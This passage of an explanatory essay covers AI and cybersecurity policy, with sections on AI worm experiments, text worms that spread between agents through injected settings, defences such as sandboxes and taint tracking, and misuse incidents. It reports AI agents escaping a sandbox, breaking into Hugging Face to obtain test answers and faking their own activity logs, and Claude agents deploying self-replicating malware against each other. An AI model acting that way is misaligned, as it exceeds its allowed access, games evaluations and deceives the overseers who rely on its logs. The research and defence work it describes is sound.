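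These are improvements, but the document that set up ANCHOR-CI does not provide liability protection, the feature that companies valued most. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC gave participants this protection so that executives could discuss incidents in a group without risking trouble with regulators or antitrust law. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had relied on it to talk candidly about weaknesses.

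The 2015 Act fills only part of the gap, because Congress wrote it mainly for technical information about threats and defences. It probably does not cover an executive's admission that the company had ignored a known flaw for a year. Lawyers will therefore tell many executives not to make such admissions, although other companies could learn a lot from them.

Some companies have begun to organise on their own. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that an industry group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, wants above all to change how the US plans for a major cyber crisis.

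### An ISAC for AI

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across all critical sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies could use it to exchange reports of attacks and to brief the government, which could then warn others, such as power companies, about a new kind of malware.

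In February 2026 the project was still a draft memo that government departments were discussing, and Andersen knew of no completion date. He told reporters that officials were considering several options and wanted the right balance between government and industry leadership. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he also wanted to avoid duplicating anything private companies had already built. A private organisation had been using the name AI-ISAC since October 2025. It is separate from the government's project, and membership of one would not bring membership of the other.

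The IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the government should not create a new centre for AI threats, because AI is one of many tools attackers use and nobody has proposed an ISAC for phishing. It says existing centres already discuss AI threats and pass information to each other, and their staff know how an attack on a hospital differs from one on a bank. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI attacks with these centres.

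The IT-ISAC could lose members and influence to a new body, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument is still convincing for ordinary attacks that AI makes faster or cheaper, because a hospital has to patch the same computers whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit. It is less convincing for attacks on the AI models themselves. Daniel's example is distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a copy. He thinks the 2015 Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add such cases explicitly. AI developers can also see how customers misuse their models, which hospitals and banks can't. A regular forum for developers would be useful, but it could be a group within an existing ISAC.

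*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report whose proposal goes further than a new ISAC. It would give the AI industry the same formal status as banking or energy, with CISA as the lead agency. AI companies would get access to more federal services, but the change would also add to the work of an agency that has lost about a third of its staff.

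### The AI clearinghouse

The government moved faster on software flaws. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, requires the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't all scan the same software, find flaws and confirm that they are real, and decide which patches are most urgent and help distribute them. The clearinghouse is supposed to get flaws fixed before anybody exploits them, whereas an ISAC mainly warns its members about attacks.

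The White House (2026) announced the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun to take in reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. According to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports come in through VINCE, an existing system run by the Pittsburgh institute that also operates the CERT Coordination Center. Gold Eagle therefore uses the staff and software of the oldest American body for coordinating warnings.

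There is a good case for such a body. Luta Security, a consultancy whose founder co-wrote an international standard on reporting software flaws, points out that AI now produces reports much faster than people can check them and repair the software. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, as Lasse Collin was with XZ Utils. If ten companies use AI to scan the same program and find the same flaw, its maintainer may receive ten long reports. A clearinghouse could check them, combine them into one and send the fix to everyone who uses the program. But it needs reliable procedures for passing reports on. Luta Security's example of what happens without them is a set of CISA access keys that sat in a public GitHub repository for six months.

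Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that officials had not explained who would manage it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for Gold Eagle in the 2027 budget, and warns that a large store of information about flaws would attract attackers. Anyone who broke into it could find exploitable flaws that owners had not yet patched.

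Companies may be reluctant to take part here too. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that getting them to contribute could be one of the biggest challenges, and there was little detail about how the clearinghouse would protect them. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it quietly, so it has less reason to tell a government office first, especially one that works with the National Security Agency, which kept EternalBlue for its own use until the exploit leaked.

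The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes any state-run clearinghouse, which it expects to encourage groupthink and give large companies too much influence over their regulators. It prefers the established practice of finders reporting flaws directly to the software's maker under widely accepted rules. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so they could secure their own software. This avoids a central store of flaws and delays at a government office, but the AI company decides who gets help first, and a maintainer outside the chosen group may still receive the same report many times. The two approaches could work together if Gold Eagle handled only flaws that affect many makers at once, for which direct reporting is slow.

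In October 2026 the president also announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators and AI companies. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was missing from the plans, and it was still absent from public discussions a month later. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency has spent years building contacts with them, and nobody can rebuild those quickly in an emergency, as ICANN found in 2009 when it looked for someone to call at each national registry.

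On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Companies keep quiet about these attacks for much the same reasons as any others. Experts interviewed for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) listed insufficient data sharing among the main challenges for defenders, and said uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. One of the study's policy options is long-term legal protection for companies that share. Congress had already provided such protection for ten years, and the latest extension was due to expire three weeks after GAO published the study on 20 November.

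## Worms that use AI models: experiments and means of stopping them

Code Red, Conficker and WannaCry all carried fixed instructions, so anyone who understood one copy of a version understood the rest. In 2026 researchers built AI worms for which this is only partly true. One kind of AI worm uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose its attacks, and breaks into computers much as WannaCry did. The other kind is text that spreads through AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks such as answering email. It spreads without breaking into anything, because agents that read the text store it and repeat it to each other.

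No AI worm seems to have spread outside a laboratory by early December 2026. Shai-Hulud and its descendants did real damage, but they spread by running fixed code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews evidence up to 5 August 2026. The real incidents it covers include agents that crossed boundaries on their own and agents that published software packages, but it treats AI worms as laboratory demonstrations.

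### A worm that plans each attack

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe the most complete AI worm so far. They used an open-weight model from 2025, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's service, and did not train it further. The model fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip most language models run on) with 80 gigabytes of memory.

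Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and repeat failed attacks. The researchers therefore wrote software that divided each attack into eight phases, from scanning the network to starting a new copy. In each phase, the software prompted the model first to make a plan, then to reject anything that had already failed, and then to choose one action. If several steps brought no progress, the worm switched to another approach or another machine. The researchers withheld the code and many details.

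The test network had 33 virtual machines, or simulated computers, which ran various versions of Linux and Windows and stood in for servers, office workstations and small internet-connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness of a kind that real companies have. Some were published software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one machine with no information about the others and operated for seven days without human help.

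On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and seven at most. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Slammer infected most of its targets within minutes.

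Most individual attacks failed, usually because of faulty code rather than a bad plan. The worm gained administrator control in 44% of attempts, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. The worm made up for this by retrying. If three copies each have an independent 37% chance against the same machine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. In practice, some machines were harder than others, and the spread slowed once the easy ones ran out.

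The worm could also use flaws that became public after the model's training. The researchers set up three machines with flaws from April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to the published descriptions. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would leave owners far less time to patch than the two months they had before WannaCry.

The setting made it easier for the worm to spread. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine. None ran antivirus or other detection software, and nobody was defending the network. The researchers also had too few GPUs to run everything on captured machines, so they used a shared pool to answer the worm's queries, which may have sped up the spread.

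Other choices held the worm back. The model was small and already dated, and the researchers gave the worm no means of hiding. A real company network would presumably slow this worm considerably, and a better model would speed it up, but nobody has published a test that combines the two.

### Copying a model to another machine

A worm that carries its own model also has to get the model running on each new machine. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested this skill alone. They gave two open-weight models software tools and told each to make a separate, running copy of itself. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. Neither had to break into anything, because both already had access to the machine.

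Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues ran broader tests that also covered obtaining resources, stealing a model's files and keeping a copy running for a long time. They concluded that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly. This is consistent with the Fudan result, since copying files on a machine the model already controls is probably the easiest part of self-replication.

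Both sets of results are now out of date. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports on a later study in which models had to hack into computers and copy themselves onto them. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

Researchers at Anthropic then tested whether a worm could run without expensive GPUs. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that a small model had got a language model working on eight of nine types of hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two further experiments. In one, the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each.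 No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly.

In the other experiment, Zhou and Freeman put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, and told it to spread. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

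Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. He is right that the experiment shows very little about breaking into devices. But the Mirai botnet had already shown that cheap devices are easy to take over, and it was less certain that they could run a model. Nobody has yet shown a small model carrying out the whole attack on real devices.

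Such a worm would also spread slowly. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. WannaCry infections probably doubled in less than an hour. At one doubling every three days, a worm would take about two months to grow from one device to a million.

### Text that spreads between agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, a free agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, edit files and exchange messages with people and other agents. At the start of every session, it rereads its settings files, which the language model treats as authoritative.

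The worm's text can reach an agent through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message from another agent. An agent that accepts the text copies it into its settings, acts on it after every restart, and passes it on in shared chats. The agent does all this with its ordinary permissions because its language model cannot reliably tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's.

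The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the text, carried out its harmful instruction after a restart and passed the text on. By this measure, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded. The rate varied with the agent's language model, from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-ons were the most effective means of attack, at 82%. In 90 further trials with five restarts each, no agent removed the text by itself.

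When agents passed the text on in direct messages, they reworded it, and the instructions became vaguer each time. In a test that stopped at five steps, these chains lasted three steps on average, compared with 4.8 for add-ons.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several defences. Written warnings in the agent's settings helped somewhat. The strictest, which told the agent never to change its own files at a stranger's request, reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. They also tested two controls that OpenClaw already includes, with these results:

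| Control | Agent stored the text | Harmful instruction ran | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands the agent may run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the commands they could run were limited, infected agents did no harm themselves but kept infecting others. The sandbox confines everything the agent does to a temporary environment that disappears at the end of the session, along with any change to the settings. The worm therefore cannot survive a restart, whatever the language model outputs.

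Almost nobody seems to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had it switched on. The owners had not all ignored security, since 29 of 36 backups of settings that people had actually used required a login. A login keeps strangers from commanding the agent directly, but it doesn't stop the worm, which arrives in text that the agent reads during a session its owner has authorised. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and only 14 of the files came from active deployments, so the true share of users who switch the sandbox on could be somewhat above zero.

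A rough calculation shows that an outbreak would die out if more than about 68% of agents ran in the sandbox. The researchers assume that each infected agent meets five others in every round of contact. At a 63% success rate, it infects about 3.15 of them while most are still clean. If a share s of agents ran in the sandbox, that figure would be 3.15 × (1 − s), which falls below one when s is more than about 68%. Getting two thirds of owners to change a setting would be very difficult, but OpenClaw's developers could switch the sandbox on by default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Real chats also contain many other messages, and people who might notice something odd, so a real outbreak would probably spread more slowly than in the laboratory.

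Zha and Wang (2026) found in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that text worms can spread from one agent program to another. They tested three programs, which they did not name because the makers were still working on fixes. After a single message, the worm spread without any human action along a chain of three agents in each program, and along a chain that mixed programs. The agents' scheduled checks for new work were enough to keep it going.

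Taking away permissions had a cost. An agent that could not send messages kept the worm but did not spread it, while one that could not write files spread the worm but did not keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm, but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. Zha and Wang propose blocking a sequence of events instead:

untrusted text enters a file → the agent reads the file → the agent takes a risky action

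The paper's software marks any file that has received untrusted text and prevents the language model from reading it while the agent can still take risky actions, such as messaging other agents. The paper proves that no worm of this kind can complete its cycle if the software checks every read and never loses a mark. In tests on one of the three programs, the software blocked every attack the paper had demonstrated.

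The proof depends on those conditions, which may be hard to meet in a large program. The software is also conservative, so an agent that reads a lot of outside text could be unable to do much. Zha and Wang have not yet published measurements of how much the checks slow an agent down. They tested the attack on only two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old by 2026.

### Which earlier methods still work

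| Method | Worm that plans its attacks | Worm made of text |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | Closes one route among many | The maker of the agent software can break the cycle |
| Registering or removing an address | The worm needs no fixed address | Helps if the text depends on a web page |
| Cutting the operator's channel | The worm needs no orders | Stops new orders but not the spread |
| Recognising the code | Works if the worm does not hide | Difficult when agents reword the text |
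| Separating machines | Reduces what each copy can reach | A sandbox stops the spread |

Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise told Mousicos (*AI Worms*, 2026) that defenders traditionally stopped a worm by "plugging that specific hole". One Microsoft patch closed the hole WannaCry used. On Guan and colleagues' network, fixing any one flaw would have protected only a machine or two. Patching still works against a worm like theirs, but owners also have to fix weak passwords and careless settings, which software makers can't patch.

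Someone writing an AI worm could make a mistake like the one in WannaCry, but defenders could not count on every copy keeping that mistake. Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its code several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. They had planned for this, so they confined the worm to the laboratory with controls outside the virtual machines, where it could not change them. A kill switch in the worm's own code would have been much less reliable.

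Some text worms still have a conventional weak point. Two of AgentWorm's three routes relied on something that a single organisation could take down, either a web page or an add-on in the marketplace. Removing the add-on would be much like GitHub's removal of infected npm packages. The third route, direct messages between agents, cannot be taken down this way, though it produced the shortest chains.

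Cutting communications might hinder Guan and colleagues' worm even though it has no operator. Most machines on the network had no GPU, so the copies on them had to send their queries to infected machines that did. If one of those machines went offline, the copies switched to another. Defenders would therefore have to block all such connections, not just take over one server.

Their prototype would have been fairly easy to detect because it connected to unusual network ports, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same stolen passwords in many places. The researchers warn that a real attacker could have the model hide these signs. Attackers can also evade scans for suspicious text. Hermes Agent, a program similar to OpenClaw, checks new add-ons against more than 65 rules. Its scanner blocked the original AgentWorm add-ons every time, but after Zhang and colleagues altered them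 to pass, 57% of the attacks succeeded.

Dividing a network into sections works against both fixed and adaptive worms, because a copy can attack only the machines it can reach. Guan and colleagues call their undivided network a worst case. They recommend two old measures, dividing networks and checking identity at every connection.

### Hosted and open-weight models

An attacker could also build a worm that queries a model hosted on an AI company's servers. Every copy would then depend on that company, which can close accounts within minutes, without a court order or the help of a hundred registries. This would be a better point of control than the WannaCry address, because it would exist by design and the company would already know about it.

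Companies already use this power against other attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In an earlier espionage campaign, which Guan and colleagues cite, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, and people intervened at only four to six points. The evidence comes from Anthropic itself and cannot include misuse the company did not notice.

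A worm might not need a malicious author. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three copies of Claude, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers gave them competing goals for the same piece of software, and the agents used self-replicating malware against each other. A company that runs the model can at least check its own records for such behaviour.

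Stolen credentials would weaken this control. Many businesses keep access keys for hosted models on their computers, and Guan and colleagues note that a future worm could collect and use them. Its queries would then appear to come from hundreds of ordinary customers. The company could still block queries that looked like the worm's, but it might have to cut off some of the victims too. A text worm spreads through the victims' own agents, so withdrawing the model would stop the agents' normal work as well as the worm.

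Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using hosted models, and concluded that even perfect controls at AI companies would not have stopped it. An attacker who runs such a model privately can also work around its built-in refusals, and no company sees the queries.

### The need for computing power

A worm that uses an open-weight model still needs a machine that can run it. Guan and colleagues designated five of their 33 machines as GPU hosts. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up its model and a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts. A company usually knows where its large GPUs are, so it could protect those machines first and watch them for unexplained activity. People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded computers, and a language model that runs for days on somebody else's GPU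 is also hard to overlook.

Protecting these machines would not be enough, because in the experiment infected computers outside the network supplied the model's answers at first. A company would also have to block connections to unfamiliar machines. The approach also depends on GPUs remaining scarce. On its website, cleverhans, the research group says it expects a worm's supply of computing power to grow as more consumer devices become able to run language models. The TV box experiment supports this expectation, though a worm that needs 15 boxes to run one model would have to take over that many before it could use the model.

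### How serious the danger is

Page (2026) found in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that experts disagreed about how much alarm the June experiment justified. The case for calm is that the worm was slow, easy to detect and never faced a defended network. These are good reasons to doubt that this prototype could have caused another WannaCry. They are weaker grounds for calm about future worms, because most failed attacks came from coding errors, and language models have become much better at coding since 2025. Mitchell Spicer of the company Revelion AI told Mousicos that his main concern was that AI could make it cheaper to find weaknesses and new targets, rather than speed.

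A person who uses AI to write an ordinary worm may be a more immediate danger. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that the hardest part of making a worm like WannaCry is what they call an elite exploit. An elite exploit, such as EternalBlue, works on widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control.

Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so the figures are rough. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both answers predate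 Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti think they now look conservative.

A worm of this type could spread as quickly as WannaCry or Slammer. But it would still be a fixed program that exploits a particular flaw, which defenders could patch, and any mistake its author made would be in every copy. The adaptive worm needs no highly sophisticated exploit and doesn't depend on a single flaw, but it has so far taken days to do what a conventional worm does in minutes. An attacker could try to combine the two, using a fast exploit on most machines and a language model on the rest.

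Defenders can use the same models. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm's software to find weaknesses so that owners can fix them before an attack. Import AI describes defensive agents that people would release onto the internet as "white blood cells". Welchia was a crude version of this idea in 2003, and it congested the networks it was supposed to protect. Defensive agents would be much safer if they ran only on networks whose owners had agreed to them, but they would then miss the neglected machines where worms survive longest.

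The experts and forecasters also considered giving defenders access to a powerful model four months before its developer released it openly. The median respondent in both groups thought this would reduce the risk, as would keeping the model on the company's servers with safeguards. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the later release would cancel much of the benefit. Early access helps only if owners install the resulting fixes. At the June worm's pace, an organisation that closed serious weaknesses within three days could stay ahead of it, but most owners took far longer in past outbreaks.

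## Whether an AI crisis would depend on the same kind of chance

To stop WannaCry, Hutchins needed only a copy of the worm, which he got with a fellow researcher's help, and a computer to run it on. Someone who suspected that criminals were using a hosted AI model to attack hospitals could not start in the same way, because the company that runs the model keeps its files and the logs of what customers asked and how the model answered. The company also employs most of the people who know the model well, and governments rely mostly on what it tells them. Having fifty researchers instead of one helps only if all fifty can examine the code. With a closed model, one company's staff do nearly all of the examining, so a great deal could depend on whether they notice misuse and whether their managers disclose it.

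The opposing argument is that an AI crisis would depend less on chance. Nobody knew in advance who would be able to stop the worms of 1988 and 2017, but everybody knows which few companies run the most capable models. These companies pay teams to look for misuse, can close an account within minutes, and must report some incidents by law. Governments also test models. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that the UK body has made steadily harder since 2023. A state evaluator can therefore learn that a model is dangerous without relying on a chance discovery.

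### The spying campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company's threat intelligence team, which looks for people misusing its models, noticed a group using Claude to break into computer networks. The report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate separately. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it, and a person then needed two to ten minutes to check the work and approve the break-in. The deception worked until the attack had gone on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection.

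The investigation took ten days. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and shared information with the authorities and industry partners. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic did.

In this case, the problem was found by people whose job was to look for it. A victim's security staff might have noticed their own break-in, but they could hardly have seen that it was connected to about 30 others through one AI service. By September 2026 such work was routine, and Anthropic published a misuse report covering 37 separately labelled groups.

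Still, almost everything known about the 2025 campaign comes from the company whose model carried it out. The report doesn't name the victims or the authorities, and it gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the campaign went unnoticed. Defenders also had some of the same kind of luck that helped contain earlier worms. The attackers chose a service whose operator was watching, and they had to check Claude's results because it sometimes invented passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

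### The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that began inside an AI company. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, one of them unreleased. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and put the agents in a sandbox with no internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

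Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion and contained it. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI's post said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal account that the models were loose on the internet for several days before anyone stopped them. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have noticed the odd behaviour before it worked out who had been harmed. In late August OpenAI conceded that it could have prevented the attack by responding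 faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Paid staff at both companies made the discovery, so it did not happen by chance. But for at least five days, only OpenAI could identify the attacker that the victim and the police were dealing with. It was also lucky that the test answers were at a technology company with a capable security team. A school district holding the same file might not have noticed anything.

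The public account depended on what each company chose to publish. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compares the victim's 23-page report with OpenAI's much shorter one. OpenAI later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to the news site Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which is worrying because a company's advantage over outsiders comes largely from its logs. But OpenAI restricted the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Reuters later connected OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website, another incident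 from May that the company had not disclosed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any known attack with the model. The company had concluded from its own tests that the model was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave access only to selected defenders, under the name Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic said the model had by then found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

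Some security experts thought the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model was exaggerated. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger, while people in the industry reacted more calmly, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and distinguished between two skills.

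The evidence of Mythos Preview's progress was clearer for writing exploits for known flaws than for finding new ones. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploit writing into an index and found the model seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms. There was stronger evidence that the model raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves the people who check the reports a lot of time.

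The seven-month figure gives a rough idea of how long the head start would last. If other developers kept to the trend, they would match the model around November 2026, or as early as July at the short end of the interval. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that restricting one company's model was already becoming pointless. Defenders also had to use the head start to fix the flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching them.

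Glasswing gave defenders the kind of advance warning they lacked before WannaCry, when the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself. It made discovery depend less on luck because one company tested its model, disliked the result and delayed selling it. No law required the company to restrict the model, and a competitor could have reached the same ability first and decided differently. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes access as going to a few major technology companies. This is sensible for patching widely used software quickly, but it leaves many smaller maintainers waiting.

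### The weaknesses in cryptography

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic found and published in July 2026. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. Outsiders could check the work. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, explains that this was easy for HAWK because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check, since even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

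The companies handled the next discoveries very differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, kept their methods secret and restricted access to the findings. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods built on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

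Secrecy is easier to justify here than it would have been with WannaCry. Publishing the kill switch's address helped defenders and hardly anyone else, but publishing a method for breaking encryption would help attackers until the old encryption was replaced everywhere, which takes years. Two companies also made their discoveries independently, which suggests that no single lucky researcher was essential and that a foreign laboratory could probably do the same.

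But outsiders have to act on very little information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government notices from 2 December. In one, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A hospital with money to replace half its systems this year cannot tell from either notice which half to choose.

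The government's role is also unclear. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA disputes such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Whatever the agency asked for, the public can't see who decides or by what rules. The arrangement worked this time partly because both companies came forward.

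### What companies have to report

Reporting laws are supposed to make governments less dependent on a company's goodwill. These are the main ones for developers of the largest models.

| Rules | Incidents covered | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death after the theft of a model's files or a loss of control; a catastrophe; some dangerous deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
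| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | The state, which is creating an office for AI in its Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
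| The EU's voluntary code of practice | The same, plus serious security breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office |

The American laws apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk and so falls under its rule. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

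California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A senior official at the emergency office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories require physical injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents arguably met the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to establish. Often nobody can judge these points before an investigation, which a report is supposed to start.

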